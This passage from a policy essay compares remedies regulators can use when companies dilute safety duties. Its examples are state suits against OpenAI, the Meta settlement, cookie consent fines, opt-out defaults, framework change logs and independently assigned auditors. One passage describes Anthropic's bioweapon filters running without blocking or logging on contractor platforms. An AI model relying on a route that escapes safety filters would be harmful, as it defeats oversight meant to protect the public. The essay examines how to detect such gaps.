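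The states still have to prove these allegations. OpenAI replied that it works with outside experts and that ChatGPT has protections designed for children. In August, the company had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI also said that safety policies should apply to the whole industry instead of one company.

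Lawsuits like these have an advantage over a fine for breaking a framework, because the states can compare what OpenAI told the public with how ChatGPT behaved. OpenAI cannot defend itself just by showing that it followed its own procedures. Courts can also order a company to hand over internal documents, so the states can learn more of what the company knows. But the states can usually act only after people have been hurt, and companies may respond by making fewer public claims rather than by making their products safer.

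A settlement can change the product as well as compensate for past harm. In August 2026, Meta agreed to strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. Levy notes that the measures did not bind Meta's competitors, although Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar ones.

### Choosing a remedy for each kind of loss

Regulators have several ways to stop a requirement from shrinking, but each addresses a different cause.

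| Remedy | The loss it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A precise rule | A company interprets a vague duty in its own favour | The company meets the rule in a way that protects nobody |
| A mandatory protective default | People must find and use an optional setting | The company pressures people to change the setting |
| Tests of the running system | A safeguard exists on paper or works only in some places | The company prepares for the test |
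| A public log of changes | A company weakens its policy without anyone noticing | The company announces the change and makes it anyway |
| Auditors chosen by somebody else | An auditor pleases the company to keep its business | The auditor lacks skill or access |

A precise rule helped French regulators change how Google asks for cookie consent. In January 2022, they announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Anyone could check this by counting clicks, and the regulators could act under French cookie rules without waiting for Ireland's regulator. By April, Google had begun adding a "Reject all" button in Europe. But precise rules can become outdated. CSIS notes that better training methods may give smaller models dangerous abilities, and those models would fall below a fixed computing limit like the one in SB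 53.

Evidence from advertising supports **mandatory defaults**. Under a voluntary US programme, people could opt out of adverts based on their online behaviour. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) found in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* that only 0.23 percent of American advert displays went to people who had opted out. A far larger share of Americans tell pollsters they dislike such tracking, so most of them evidently never used the setting. Adverts shown to people who had opted out earned websites 52 percent less. If tracking were off by default, advertisers might adapt and reduce that loss, but some free websites would probably struggle.

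**Testing the running system** would have helped Anthropic. The filters it introduced for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 worked for ordinary customers, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the company's models. The roughly 50,000 people with access had about 133 million exchanges with the models before Anthropic fixed the problem in April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody reviewing the logs would have noticed.

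Anthropic disclosed this failure itself. An automatic daily test could have found it much earlier by sending a request that the filters should block along every route to the model. Such a test costs little, but it works only if somebody has a complete list of the routes. Car regulators faced a similar problem with diesel emissions, and the EU began requiring road tests for new car models in 2017. Roadside measurements later showed that diesel cars approved under the new tests emitted much less nitrogen oxide, though manufacturers had to pay for better equipment.

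**Public change logs** are the easiest of these remedies, since a company already knows what it has changed. SB 53 requires companies to explain material changes to a compliance framework, but the company initially decides which changes are material. Anthropic's log let outsiders see that the company had excluded more insiders from its security standard, while OpenAI's list didn't mention that it had dropped a testing requirement. Regulators could avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish every version of their frameworks, so that anyone could compare them automatically.

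The strongest experimental evidence concerns **auditors whom the audited company does not choose**. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, had other technicians repeat some of the measurements, and later added bonuses for accuracy.

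These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it is unclear from the trial how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements or bonuses. Auditing AI is also harder than measuring smoke, and few people are qualified to do it. A central fund could still pay for work like METR's. Each company would contribute what it would otherwise have paid its own auditor, and a public body would choose which auditor to send.
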